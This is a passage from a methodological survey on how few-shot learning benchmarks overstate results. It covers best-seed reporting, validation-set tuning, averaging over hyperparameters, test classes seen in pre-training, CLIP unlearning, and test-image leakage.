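The third column uses the spread from the three-seed example, and the last uses Llama-3.1-8B's spread across orders of 32 geometry examples. For Llama, reporting the best of ten orders instead of the average would raise the score from 22% to about 34%, with the same model and examples.

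Reporting only the best seed distorts comparisons more when groups try different numbers of seeds. If two equally good methods each have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, a group that reports the best of ten seeds will lead one that reports the best of three by 1.4 points on average. Authors often spend more runs on their own method than on the older ones they compare it with, so this error tends to favour new methods.

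It can also hide how good an old method is. The survey cites a 2020 study in which researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, many times and kept the best result, which beat some of BERT's more recent variants. Unless those newer models got the same number of attempts, the difference in scores reflects how many seeds each group tried more than which model is better.

Running more tests makes an average more precise, but it also tends to raise the best score. The best score can still be useful if a paper labels it as an upper limit. *Order Matters* does this with up to 128 example orders per prompt, and plots the highest test score next to the average. A user couldn't find that best order without the test answers. They could choose an order using separate labelled data, but a few-shot user may not have any extra.

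## Tuning: labelled examples that a real user would not have

Before a model can learn from a few examples, someone has to choose the prompt wording, the number of training steps, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and other settings. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. If that set has hundreds of labelled examples, the result depends on all of them, even if the paper reports it as four-shot.

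### Tuned and true few-shot learning

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) named this practice "tuned few-shot learning" and argued that it isn't few-shot learning. Anyone with a large validation set could train on it, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary model trained on all the labels. In "true" few-shot learning, researchers must use the same few examples both for training and for choosing the settings.

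They tested two rules for doing this. Cross-validation divides the examples into K parts, called folds. The model trains on all the folds but one, predicts the labels in that one, and repeats this until every fold has had its turn:

cross-validation score = average over k of [ loss on fold k after training on all the other folds ]

The loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so lower is better. With five examples, counting correct answers would produce too many ties.

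The other rule, minimum description length, puts the folds in order and lets the model train only on the earlier ones:

description-length score = average over k of [ loss on fold k after training on folds 1 to k − 1 ]

With five examples, the model predicts the first label with no examples to learn from, the second from one example and the fifth from four. The name comes from data compression. If a model predicts each label well from the earlier examples, a sender needs few bits to transmit the labels. A method that compresses labels well should also predict new ones well.

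Perez and colleagues first used the rules to choose prompts for factual questions, such as where Dante was born. They tested nine language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on 41 kinds of question, with about 12 candidate prompts for each and five labelled examples. Prompts chosen by either rule scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Increasing the number of examples from five to 40 did not consistently improve the results.

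They then studied ADAPET, which fine-tunes a language model called ALBERT and was at the time the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. They tried four stopping points for training and four values for the share of words the model has to fill in during training, which makes 16 combinations. They repeated the experiment with four different sets of 32 training examples.

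| How the combination was chosen | Average score on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Best of 16, using the evaluation data | 77.2 |
| At random (mean of 16) | 73.9 |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Worst of 16 | 69.4 |

Choosing a combination by cross-validation lost 1.7 to 8.0 points per task compared with the best combination, or 2 to 10% of the score. Neither rule did better than choosing at random.

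Some of the 77.2 is luck, as when researchers report only their best seed. By chance alone, the best of 16 equally good combinations would score about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. This makes the loss look larger than it is, but it doesn't change how the two rules compare with a random choice, which gets no such advantage.

With cross-validation, ADAPET fell behind PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8), two earlier methods that it had seemed to beat. But the PET and iPET scores came from those methods' own paper, and Perez and colleagues thought it unlikely that such sophisticated methods had been designed without validation data. A fair ranking required running all the methods under the same rules.

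### Splitting 64 labels

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *FewNLU*, did that for seven of the SuperGLUE tasks. They first compared six ways of splitting 64 labelled examples into a part for training and a part for checking. For each combination of settings, the model trained on four splits, and the combination with the best average on the checking parts went on to the test. The rank correlation in this table measures how well the order of the settings on the checking parts matched their order on the test set:

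| Method | How it splits the examples | Average test score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | Random halves, drawn afresh each time | 79.0 | 0.72 |
| Cross-validation | Four quarters, each used once for checking | 78.7 | 0.44 |
| Bagging | Training examples drawn with repeats, the rest for checking | 77.6 | 0.67 |
| Minimum description length | Training on one half and the earlier pieces of the other, checking on the next piece | 77.0 | 0.37 |
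| Random sampling | Two separate draws, which may overlap | 76.9 | 0.61 |
| Model-informed | Two clusters of dissimilar examples | 75.4 | 0.57 |

Zheng and colleagues recommend Multi-Splits. Its lead of 0.3 points over cross-validation means little, because scores on single tasks typically varied by 1 to 5 points between runs. The correlations are a better argument, though they also depend on the task, ranging from 0.40 to 0.95 for Multi-Splits. Researchers can also add runs with Multi-Splits and still check on 32 examples each time, whereas adding runs in cross-validation makes the checking sets smaller.

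They then ran the methods with Multi-Splits and compared the results with the published ones. These are the scores with ALBERT on COPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, and RTE, where it decides whether one text follows from another:

| Method | COPA, published | COPA, rerun | RTE, published | RTE, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 95.0 | 81.8 | 69.8 | 72.8 |
| iPET | 95.0 | 84.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
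| FlipDA | 89.2 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| ADAPET | 89.0 | 81.8 | 76.5 | 74.3 |
| P-tuning | 87.0 | 85.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| PET with an extra training objective | 86.7 | 85.8 | 62.2 | 71.5 |

PET went from joint first to joint last on COPA, and P-tuning did the same on RTE. Zheng and colleagues write that earlier work generally overestimated scores on both tasks. That is right for COPA, where all six scores fell, but on RTE three fell and three rose.

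Some of the new rankings are no more certain than the old ones. Zheng and colleagues point out that ADAPET used to lead P-tuning on COPA and now trails it. The new gap is 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 points based on the spread over four runs. P-tuning's fall of 13 points on RTE is much harder to attribute to chance. Rankings also depend on the language model. ADAPET leads PET by an average of 3.7 points when both use ALBERT, but the two are level when both use the larger DeBERTa.

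### Estimating accuracy from 25 images

Choosing settings only requires ranking them. A hospital that trains one model on a few scans also needs to know how accurate that model is, and it has only those scans to measure this with. Shimabucoro et al. tested whether this is possible in 5-way 5-shot image tasks. They estimated each model's accuracy from the task's 25 labelled images alone, then compared the estimate with the model's accuracy on a much larger query set.

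Five-fold cross-validation was the best of the four methods tested. On miniImageNet, its accuracy estimates for ProtoNet averaged 64.0%, close to the true average of 66.1%. On single tasks, however, the average error was 9.0 points, and up to 13.6 for other learning methods. Estimates from a single held-out set of images were off by 17 to 26 points.

Most of the 9-point error is unavoidable with so few images. If a model is right 65% of the time, the share it gets right out of 25 images has a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 25), or 9.5 points, so the average error is about 7.6 points. Splitting the images more cleverly can't remove this error, because that would take more labels or information from other tasks.

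Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one image at a time, can badly underestimate accuracy. When one lion image is held out, the model trains on four images of lions and five of each other class, so the test image always comes from the class with the fewest examples. For MAML on miniImageNet, leave-one-out gave an average estimate of 17.4%, worse than guessing, when the true accuracy was 59.8%.

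Shimabucoro et al. also used the estimates to pick one of five learning methods for each task. On miniImageNet, the best result from picking task by task was 64.3%, lower than the 66.1% from always using ProtoNet. On CIFAR-FS, another image benchmark, picking task by task gave 73.4%, compared with 72.1% for the best single method. In the preprint, Shimabucoro et al. called effective selection unlikely with current procedures, but they are more optimistic about it in the journal version.

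### Validation sets in recent image papers

Large validation sets are still in use. *LAMP* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines predictions from several layers of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions, and uses labelled validation images to choose the mixture. In the four-shot test on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs in ten classes, the method has 40 labelled images for training and 5,400 for tuning, or four and 540 per class. With only one validation image per class, the tuning mostly fell back to the simpler baseline.

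*Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that several rival methods were tuned on the ImageNet test set itself, and proposes public images found by search as a substitute for validation data. In *Few-Shot, Now for Real* (2025), Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues consider an extra validation set unrealistic in medicine and adapt their models without one.

There is good evidence that some methods can manage without extra labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, studied classifiers that represent each class by a blend of its text description and its few labelled images:

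class representation = λ × average of the images + (1 − λ) × text

The blend's only setting is λ. Across ten datasets and five pre-trained models, choosing λ by leave-one-out on the support set came within 0.9 points of choosing it on the test set. Two simple linear classifiers that need no validation data beat the blend tuned on the test set by 1.9 and 1.5 points on average.

This doesn't contradict Perez and colleagues, who had the harder problem of choosing among a dozen prompts with five examples. Li and colleagues set only one number, and for an image task with 47 classes and four shots per class they had 188 labelled images to do it with.

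### Averaging over settings: FewTrans

With only one labelled example per class, the examples can't be split into training and validation sets. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, therefore avoid choosing settings. Their benchmark, FewTrans, instead averages the predictions of models trained with many different settings.

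They first measured how much the settings matter. On 50 one-shot EuroSAT tasks, they fine-tuned DINOv2 with nine settings, apparently three learning rates for the pre-trained layers combined with three for the new final layer. Average accuracy ranged from 42.5% to 71.0%, with six settings above 61% and the other three below 46%. In the same experiment on Aircraft, a set of aeroplane photographs, the choice of settings made little difference, and accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 61.9%.

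The averaging works as follows:

1. Find the settings that work best on average on a labelled dataset outside the benchmark.
2. Build a grid around them. Each learning rate takes its best value, five times that and a fifth of it. For the length of training, add ten epochs (passes through the data) to the best number, then use a third, two thirds and all of the result. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings.
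3. For every few-shot task, train one model with each setting.
4. For each query image, average the models' scores for each class and pick the class with the highest average.

With N settings, the final score of class c for image x is

S_c(x) = (1/N) × [ g₁,c(x) + g₂,c(x) + … + g_N,c(x) ]

where g₁,c(x) is the score from the model trained with the first setting. On EuroSAT, averaging over learning rates reached 70.2%, and adding the different training lengths raised this to 70.7%. The single settings had a mean of only 60.0%, so the poor ones did little harm.

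That isn't guaranteed, because the formula averages raw scores instead of counting votes. Suppose three models score an image 4, 3 and 1 for "forest" and 1, 2 and 2 for "river". The averages are 2.7 and 1.7, so the answer is forest. If the third model had given river a score of 9, the answer would have been river, even though two of the three models scored forest higher.

### Do elaborate methods beat plain fine-tuning?

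FewTrans has ten datasets with 600 tasks each. A task has 2 to 15 classes on most datasets and up to ten training images per class, in unequal numbers. Luo and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with methods designed to adapt a model more cleverly. These are average accuracies over the ten datasets:

| Test with CLIP | Plain fine-tuning | Best elaborate method |
|---|---|---|
| Image network only | 81.0% | 82.3% (TSA) |
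| Image and text networks, same classes as in training | 82.7% | 81.5% (CoCoOp) |
| Image and text networks, other classes from the same dataset | 71.3% | 68.7% (KgCoOp) |

In the last test, CLIP without adaptation scored 69.3%, better than all six elaborate methods. Luo and colleagues conclude that work on adapting such models is not making progress.

Because the confidence intervals overlap, they say that all the methods except the simplest perform similarly for the image network alone. But the interval given for the overall averages, about ±1.0, appears to be just the mean of the ten datasets' intervals. Averaging over ten datasets reduces the random error, so the interval for plain fine-tuning should be about ±0.3. TSA, which adds small trainable modules to the network, is therefore clearly ahead by 1.3 points on these datasets, and by 5.6 on Fungi, a set of mushroom species.

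All the methods ran on the same tasks, so the paired tests that Lafargue and colleagues recommend would be even more precise. Luo and colleagues report paired tests for only one elaborate method, LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small additions to its weights. Over what they describe as 6,000 tasks, LoRA scored 77.66% and plain fine-tuning 76.81%, a difference of 0.85 points (p = 9 × 10⁻⁷). LoRA scored higher on nine of the ten datasets, and significantly higher on four of those nine.

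They call the 0.85-point gap negligible because the effect size is only 0.22. This effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the per-task differences, so it measures how consistent the lead is across tasks, not whether 0.85 points is worth having.

The number of tasks is also in doubt. A paired test computes

t = effect size × √n

With an effect size of 0.22 and 6,000 tasks, t would be about 17 and p would be below 10⁻⁶⁰. The published p-value corresponds to a t of about 4.9, which fits roughly 500 tasks, or 50 per dataset. The single-dataset results also fit 50 tasks each.

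LoRA's overall lead is significant with either number. On six datasets, however, Luo and colleagues found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the methods are equal on those datasets, because they used only 50 tasks for each. On Aircraft, they would not have detected a gap of less than about 1.2 points.

So plain fine-tuning is hard to beat by much when only CLIP's image network is involved, and it beats the specialised methods when the text network is involved too. The paper claims in one passage that full fine-tuning "consistently outperforms" methods like LoRA, but in the benchmark's own results for the image network, all seven such methods are slightly ahead.

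### What averaging rewards and what it costs

Averaging favours methods that are insensitive to their settings. If one method scores 72% with the right learning rate and 45% with the others, and a second scores 70% with all of them, the second will probably have the higher average. Luo and colleagues want this, because a real user can't find the right learning rate. However, they report a correlation of only 0.38 between a method's sensitivity and the accuracy it loses through averaging, so sensitivity accounts for only about 14% of the variation in that loss.

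Averaging can also raise a method's score without making any single model more accurate, so the averaged score doesn't measure how accurate one trained model is. On Aircraft, averaging reached 63.3%, compared with 61.9% for the best single setting, because models trained differently make different mistakes.

The results also depend on the range of settings. Three of the nine EuroSAT settings failed, and a grid that extended further in the direction of those three would have contained more failures. Accuracy stayed stable when Luo and colleagues changed the spacing from a factor of five to factors of three and ten, but those grids all had the same centre. The paper describes grids of 27 settings for image models and 15 for models with text, but says elsewhere that every method used nine.

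The amount of computation grows with the number of settings, since 27 settings mean training 27 models for every task. Luo and colleagues report 13.3 hours on one graphics processor for 600 tasks with plain fine-tuning and 5.5 hours with LoRA. Running the settings one after another needs no extra memory during training, but anyone using the result has to keep all 27 models and run each one on every new image.

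### Tuning on other datasets

The alternative is to choose the settings on other labelled datasets, fix them, and train one model on the new task. Many real users could do this. For example, a laboratory with five pictures of a new plant disease may have thousands of labelled pictures of other things. All five disease pictures can then be used for training, and the method works even with one example per class. It also complies with FLEX's ban on extra labelled data for the test tasks. Perez and colleagues thought using other datasets was more promising than choosing settings from a handful of examples, but warned against comparing such results directly with those of methods that had no other data.

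FewTrans already does half of this, because it takes the centre of its grid from another dataset. The paper labels its nine settings by their position in the grid. Assuming the middle one is the setting taken from the other dataset, that setting alone scored 71.0% on EuroSAT, slightly more than the average over all the settings. On Aircraft it scored 61.8%, and averaging added 1.5 points. In these two cases, averaging mainly protected against a bad choice of setting.

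Good settings don't always carry over from one dataset to another. Luo and colleagues found that the best training length for one-shot tasks ranged from 10 epochs on pictures of human actions to 50 on plant diseases, and the best learning rate for the pre-trained layers varied by a factor of 20 between datasets. Settings may not carry over between models either. In an early draft, Zheng and colleagues applied settings that others had used for ALBERT to DeBERTa. DeBERTa averaged 67.4% on RTE with those settings, and 70.4% after they searched for better ones by hand. Tuning on several datasets, with the same model that will be tested, should reduce both problems.

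The other datasets also have to be separate from the benchmark, and default settings have often been tuned on the benchmark itself. Perez and colleagues advise against reusing settings that earlier papers tuned on the same benchmark, because the new result then benefits from the old validation labels. They found an example in the published code for CLIP. CLIP's ImageNet score was supposed to involve no labelled examples, but the developers had tuned the prompts and class names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million labelled images. The developers reported that tuning the prompts alone had raised accuracy by 5%.

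## Image models that saw the test classes in pre-training

Careful tuning can't make a few-shot test reliable if the model has already learned the test classes. Image benchmarks have kept training and test classes separate from the start, as with miniImageNet's 64 base, 16 validation and 20 novel classes. But most researchers now start with a network that someone else has pre-trained on a far larger collection, and the split doesn't control what that network was trained on. Some groups have removed the test classes from the pre-training data and retrained, which lowers detection scores by a few points. Another group made an already trained model forget the classes, and accuracy fell by about 55 points, though the loss of exposure to those classes probably explains only part of the drop.

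### How ImageNet pre-training undoes the split

Vinyals and colleagues took miniImageNet's 100 classes from ImageNet, whose standard training set has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million labelled photographs. A network pre-trained on all of ImageNet has therefore had roughly 1,300 labelled examples of each test class before a one-shot task gives it one more, and those examples probably include the test photographs themselves.

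*Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette, 2024) lists one-shot scores on 5-way miniImageNet tasks. Three recent methods without outside pre-training score 85 to 86%, while P>M>F, which starts from a network pre-trained on outside data, scores 95.3%.

One set of tests used CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP can classify a photograph without any labelled examples. It turns each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a school bus", converts the phrase into a list of numbers, and picks the class whose numbers best match those of the photograph. With names alone, CLIP scored 99.4% on miniImageNet. With one labelled photograph per class and no names, it scored 75.1%. Averaging the two sets of predictions gave 97.6%, slightly worse than using names alone. The benchmark can't show how well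 a model learns from examples if the model makes only six errors in a thousand without them.

### Deleting the novel classes

The direct remedy is to remove the test classes from the pre-training data and train again, as Vinyals and colleagues did with 118 ImageNet classes in 2016. Object detection also needs this remedy, because a detector usually starts from a "backbone", a network pre-trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The novel classes in the PASCAL VOC benchmark are everyday things such as birds and buses, and ImageNet contains many photographs of both.

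Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Relation Reasoning for Shot-Stable Few-Shot Object Detection*, removed them as follows:

1. They looked up each novel class in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific.
2. They collected all the ImageNet classes under that entry. For "bird", these include dozens of species.
3. They deleted the photographs in those classes and pre-trained the backbone on the rest.
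4. They trained the detector in the usual two stages.

They report removing an average of 50 classes per split, but their published list has 69, 18 and 30 for the three splits, an average of 39. Of the 69, 59 are kinds of bird. They also removed slightly more than the novel classes, taking out zebras along with horses and gazelles along with sheep.

These are the average AP50 scores of four detectors before and after the removal. SRR-FSD is the group's own method.

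| Method | One shot, before | One shot, after | All 15 settings, before | All 15 settings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSRW | 17.3 | 14.5 | 28.4 | 25.0 |
| Meta R-CNN | 14.9 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 26.2 |
| TFA | 31.4 | 26.7 | 39.9 | 37.4 |
| SRR-FSD | 40.1 | 38.8 | 44.8 | 43.0 |

The one-shot columns average over the three splits, and the other two columns average over the three splits and five numbers of shots. Of the 60 individual scores, 52 fell. The average drop was between 1.8 and 4.9 points, and the ranking of the four methods stayed the same.

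Individual scores are less dependable. On split 1, TFA's one-shot score fell from 39.8 to 35.8, but its two-shot score rose from 36.1 to 39.5. Exposure to birds and buses is unlikely to explain both changes, because it would have to help with one example and hurt with two. Each score comes from the one standard training sample, without the repeats that Wang and colleagues introduced, so changes of a few points may come from retraining alone.

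SRR-FSD also uses word representations learned from text, which relate, for example, a bicycle to a motorbike. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this makes it less dependent on pre-training exposure. That fits split 1, where its average rose by 0.4 points after the removal, but on split 2 it fell by 3.4 points, more than TFA's 2.0. The word representations also expose the model to the test classes, because the text they come from surely mentions birds, buses and sofas.

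### Lost classes or lost data?

Deleting the test classes from the pre-training data keeps the network from learning about those classes in advance, which is the leakage researchers want to remove. As a side effect, the network also has fewer photographs from which to learn edges, textures and shapes in general.

Keeping test classes out of pre-training can remove many photographs. *One-Shot Object Detection with Co-Attention and Co-Excitation* (2019) pre-trained the backbone of its detector, CoAE, without any ImageNet class related to the 80 classes of COCO. That left 725 of the 1,000 classes and 933,052 of the 1,284,168 photographs, or 27% fewer photographs. According to the paper's results table, three rival detectors had backbones trained on all the classes, so CoAE competed at a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues objected that losing so many photographs may weaken the network for any purpose,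 so they removed only the novel classes of each split.

The survey *Few-Shot Object Detection* (Köhler, Eisenbach and Gross, 2021) includes results for two detectors with both kinds of backbone:

| Detector | Classes tested | Backbone trained on 1,000 classes | Backbone trained on 725 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAE | Novel | 68.2 | 63.8 |
| CoAE | Base | 60.1 | 55.1 |
| AIT, a later detector | Novel | 73.1 | 72.2 |
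| AIT, a later detector | Base | 69.2 | 67.2 |

The 275 removed classes included both base and novel classes. Base scores fell slightly more than novel scores, even though the detector later trains on plentiful labelled boxes of the base classes and so should be harmed little by missing them in pre-training. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from a weaker backbone rather than from lost knowledge of particular classes.

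This may not hold for ordinary few-shot detection. In the CoAE and AIT tests, every picture contains the object the detector is looking for. The detector has to find the object but not name it, so knowing the class matters less. Köhler and colleagues cite an experiment in which a detector received all-black pictures instead of examples and still reached an AP50 of 33.2 on VOC.

The results by split hint that lost data was not the main cause of the drop. Averaged over the four detectors, scores fell by 2.7 points on split 1, 3.3 on split 2 and 3.5 on split 3. If lost data were the main cause, split 1 should have fallen furthest, because its backbone lost 69 classes, compared with 18 for split 2 and 30 for split 3. Three splits are too few to settle the matter. A more convincing control would be to remove the same number of photographs from unrelated classes before pre-training the backbone.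 If scores fell just as far, exposure to the novel classes would have contributed nothing.

Removing novel classes from the pre-training data is also laborious, since each new set of classes needs another round of pre-training. Köhler and colleagues describe choosing classes that are already rare as an alternative, and they call it absurd to treat cats as novel when labelled pictures of cats are so plentiful. The LVIS dataset has naturally rare classes, with at most ten training examples each. Some of those classes don't appear in its validation images, though, so researchers would first have to create new splits.

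### The same problem in video

Few-shot video tests give better evidence for separating the two effects. *Closer Look at Few-Shot Video Classification* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions. The few-shot version has 64 base, 12 validation and 24 novel classes, with 100 videos per class. Knowledge from ImageNet can carry over to Kinetics even when no class names match. A network that has learned to recognise Indian elephants and drums has a head start on "riding elephant" and "playing drums".

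They trained the same simple classifier from several starting points and tested it on 10,000 5-way tasks:

| Starting point | One shot | Five shots |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 46.2% | 56.9% |
| Random weights, with more base-class videos | 58.3% | 69.9% |
| ImageNet photographs without their labels | 65.8% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet photographs with their labels | 74.6% | 86.6% |

Without ImageNet pre-training, one-shot accuracy dropped by 28.4 points. A large part of this drop came from having too little data rather than from lost exposure to the test classes. In the second row, the network trained on the same 64 classes but with 49,325 videos instead of 6,400. This recovered 12.1 points, although the network still saw no examples of the novel classes.

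The third row uses MoCo, which learns from unlabelled photographs by matching altered versions of the same picture. It recovered 19.5 of the 28.4 points, so labels account for the remaining 8.9. For the other four methods in the study, the gap between labelled and unlabelled pre-training ranged from 4.1 to 7.5 points with one shot. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to ImageNet classes that resemble the novel actions, because MoCo does as well as labelled pre-training on some other tasks.

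However, the gap doesn't measure the exact effect of exposure. MoCo still trained on the pictures of elephants and drums, so it may have learned to group them without knowing what they were called. Labels also improve a network's general ability to tell objects apart, and would probably help even if ImageNet had no elephants. To measure the effect of the overlap alone, someone would have to remove the elephants and drums from ImageNet and pre-train on the remaining images with their labels.

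Removing ImageNet pre-training lowered the same classifier's one-shot accuracy by only 10.0 points on a second dataset, Something-Something V2, compared with 28.4 on Kinetics. Something-Something V2 tests actions that people perform with all sorts of objects, so recognising the object should help less. Class overlap could therefore explain the larger drop on Kinetics, but so could the amount of training data, because the Something-Something network had 67,013 base-class videos to learn from, ten times as many as the Kinetics network.

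### Making CLIP forget

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain CLIP without the test classes, because its training data isn't public. Retraining would also take an enormous amount of computing. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri instead tried to remove the classes from the finished model.

Their method, called selective synaptic dampening, looks for weights that matter much more for the test classes than for everything else, and shrinks them. To forget dog breeds, for example, it needs a "forget set" of labelled dog photographs and a "retain set" of other pictures, such as flowers, birds and everyday objects. The importance of a weight w for either set is

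F(w) = average of (change in loss / small change in w)²

If nudging a weight barely changes the loss on dog pictures, that weight isn't important for dogs. The method then compares the two importances:

if F_forget > α × F_retain, replace w by β × w; otherwise leave it alone

β = λ × F_retain / F_forget, or 1 if that is smaller

α sets how specialised a weight must be before the method changes it, and λ controls how strongly the method shrinks it. If α is 10 and λ is 1, a weight with an importance of 50 for dogs and 2 for other pictures has a ratio of 25, which is above α, so the method multiplies the weight by 2/50, or 0.04. A weight with importances of 12 and 2 has a ratio of 6 and stays the same. The calculation takes 30 to 90 seconds per dataset on one graphics card.

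Kravets and colleagues made CLIP forget classes separately for seven datasets: dogs, cars, flowers, aircraft, birds, human actions and the general collection Caltech101. After each round, CLIP's accuracy on five other datasets typically fell by 2 or 3 points. Other methods of forgetting caused larger drops. One reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to zero but also lowered accuracy on other datasets by 36 points.

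They then tested 13 existing few-shot methods on the original CLIP and on the versions that had forgotten the test classes, with 1 to 16 examples per class. The 13 methods lost about 55 points on average. CoOp, which learns the wording of the prompt as a list of numbers, fell from an average of 71.4% to 15.3%. The group's own method, SEPRES, fell only from 75.4% to 56.4%.

### What did CLIP lose?

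A drop of 55 points is far larger than any seen after retraining without the classes. In the 2016 test by Vinyals and colleagues, the difference was less than four points. But their tasks had only five classes. These tests cover all the classes of a dataset at once, up to 200 species of bird, so accuracy can fall much further. The question is whether the forgetting procedure makes CLIP perform like a model that never saw the classes, or damages it in some other way.

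After forgetting, CLIP's average accuracy without examples is 3.5%, about four times the chance level, so it kept a little knowledge of the classes. The main results table lists this accuracy as 0.035 because that row contains fractions, although the same columns also contain percentages. On Caltech101, for instance, the table lists 0.080 without examples and 8.000 for one method with a single example per class. Misread as a percentage, 0.035 would be far below the 0.5 to 1% expected from guessing and would look like a sign of damage, as if CLIP had learned to avoid the right answer.

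Kravets and colleagues carried out a more direct check. They trained smaller versions of CLIP from scratch on ImageNet, leaving out all the dogs, all the birds or all the vehicles. They also trained one on the whole of ImageNet and made it forget the same groups. If forgetting works as intended, both kinds of model should give similar few-shot results. These are the averages over 1 to 16 examples per class:

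| Classes | 13 existing methods, never trained on them | 13 existing methods, after forgetting | SEPRES, never trained on them | SEPRES, after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 5.3% | 5.5% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Birds | 7.2% | 8.6% | 17.5% | 34.7% |
| Vehicles | 7.5% | 6.8% | 19.9% | 24.2% |

They conclude that the two settings are similar, and the averages for the 13 existing methods do agree closely. But those methods learned almost nothing. Without any examples, the models that had never trained on the classes scored 6.0% on dogs, 8.2% on birds and 7.0% on vehicles, and the 13 methods did about the same with up to 16 examples per class. When nearly every score is this low, two quite different models can get similar scores.

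The two settings give different results for SEPRES, the one method that learns a good deal from the examples. With 16 examples per class, it reached 56.4% on birds after the model was made to forget them, but only 28.6% when the model had never trained on birds. Forgetting probably hid some of the model's knowledge of birds rather than erasing it, and SEPRES could recover it from a few examples.

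The results for the full CLIP suggest that this knowledge survived in its image network. On Caltech101, 12 of the 13 existing methods scored no more than 18.2% with 16 examples per class. Six of them scored between 17.3% and 18.2%, so the same obstacle probably limited all six. SEPRES scored 71.6% with one example per class and 94.8% with 16, so the image network must still have been able to tell those classes apart.

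The likely obstacle is the text network. The existing methods start from the numbers that CLIP produces for each class name. If forgetting makes many of those names come out nearly the same, a method that has to work through the text network can't separate the classes, however good its image features are. SEPRES gets round this by adding adjustable numbers directly to the representation of each class. Only one of the 13 existing methods, TaskRes, does likewise, and it was the exception on Caltech101, with 59.8%. (It did poorly on some other datasets, so this feature isn't enough in itself.)

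A truly new class would not cause this problem to the same degree. The name of a newly discovered beetle may not be in CLIP's training data, but CLIP would still give two unfamiliar names different lists of numbers. So the 55-point drop probably combines lost class knowledge with damage to the link between pictures and names. A classifier that compares only image features and ignores names would be a useful control. If its accuracy fell only slightly after forgetting, most of the 55-point drop would have come from the names.

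The amount of forgetting affects the scores too. When CLIP also lost 25% of its general knowledge, CLIP-LoRA's average fell from 19.2% to 11.2%, while TaskRes's rose from 9.4% to 12.6%. More forgetting should not help a method learn, so these scores partly measure how each method copes with a particular kind of damage.

The ImageNet models also can't show how far the real CLIP's score would have fallen if it had been trained without dogs. They learned from about 1.3 million photographs rather than 400 million, and leaving out the dogs seems to have weakened them in general. On the remaining classes, the model trained without dogs scored 48%, against 55% for the one that had forgotten them. A CLIP trained on everything except dogs would still have seen wolves, foxes and many other animals, and might learn a new breed quite well from five pictures.

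The experiment shows that good scores on the usual datasets are not evidence that a method can teach CLIP something it doesn't know. Most of the 13 methods work by steering CLIP towards knowledge it already has. Kravets and colleagues mention new diseases and new kinds of harmful AI-generated content as cases where that would not be enough. Their figures depend too much on the forgetting procedure to predict how a method would do in such cases.

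### Copies of the test photographs

Exposure to a class is hard to measure, but researchers can count copies of test photographs if the training data is public. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched seven collections for such copies in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*. They used CLIP to convert each picture into a list of numbers, then compared the lists on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. They treated pairs above 0.98 as identical pictures and pairs from 0.95 to 0.98 as near-identical.

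All seven collections were involved in some overlap. The largest, LAION, has 407 million captioned pictures from the internet and is a common training set for open versions of CLIP. These are the shares of each benchmark's test pictures with an identical or near-identical match in LAION:

| Benchmark | Share found in LAION |
|---|---|
| OpenImages | 10.67% |
| TextCaps | 9.60% |
| ImageNet | 4.64% |
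| COCO | 4.59% |
| Flickr30k | 1.81% |

The search misses many altered copies. When Ramos and colleagues deliberately cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures, the search caught only 16% of them at a threshold of 0.95. It also produced about one false match per five million pairs in the trial, which is negligible in a collection of 32,000 pictures but perhaps not in one of 407 million. Many of the near-identical matches are different photographs of the same person or object.

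Using only the class names, a CLIP model trained on LAION scored 67.7% on the 2,281 ImageNet validation photographs with a near-identical match and 53.5% on the rest of the 50,000. That 14-point gap is much too large to be chance. But leaving out the matched photographs lowers the score for the whole benchmark by only 0.64 points, because they make up less than 5% of it.

Even the estimate of 0.64 may be too high. Pictures that appear repeatedly on the internet tend to show popular things from familiar angles, so they might be easy for any model. Ramos and colleagues compared them with a random sample of the same size, which doesn't correct for this. If memory caused the gap, the advantage should also be greatest for identical pictures, but the model scored only 60.2% on the 271 photographs with an identical match. With so few photographs, the margin of error is nearly six points, so that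 score is barely distinguishable from the overall 54.2%. Testing the same photographs on a model not trained on LAION would show how much easier they are.

Clearer evidence of memorisation is a case where leakage *lowered* the score. ImageNet's training set contains copies of 789 validation photographs, and 778 of these are labelled differently in the two sets. A standard network trained on ImageNet got only 29.2% of the 778 right, compared with 81.2% of the photographs without an exact copy. It got all 11 photographs with matching labels right. The network had evidently learned those photographs' training labels, so many of its answers were marked wrong in validation. Removing the copies raised its overall score from 80.4% to 81.2%.

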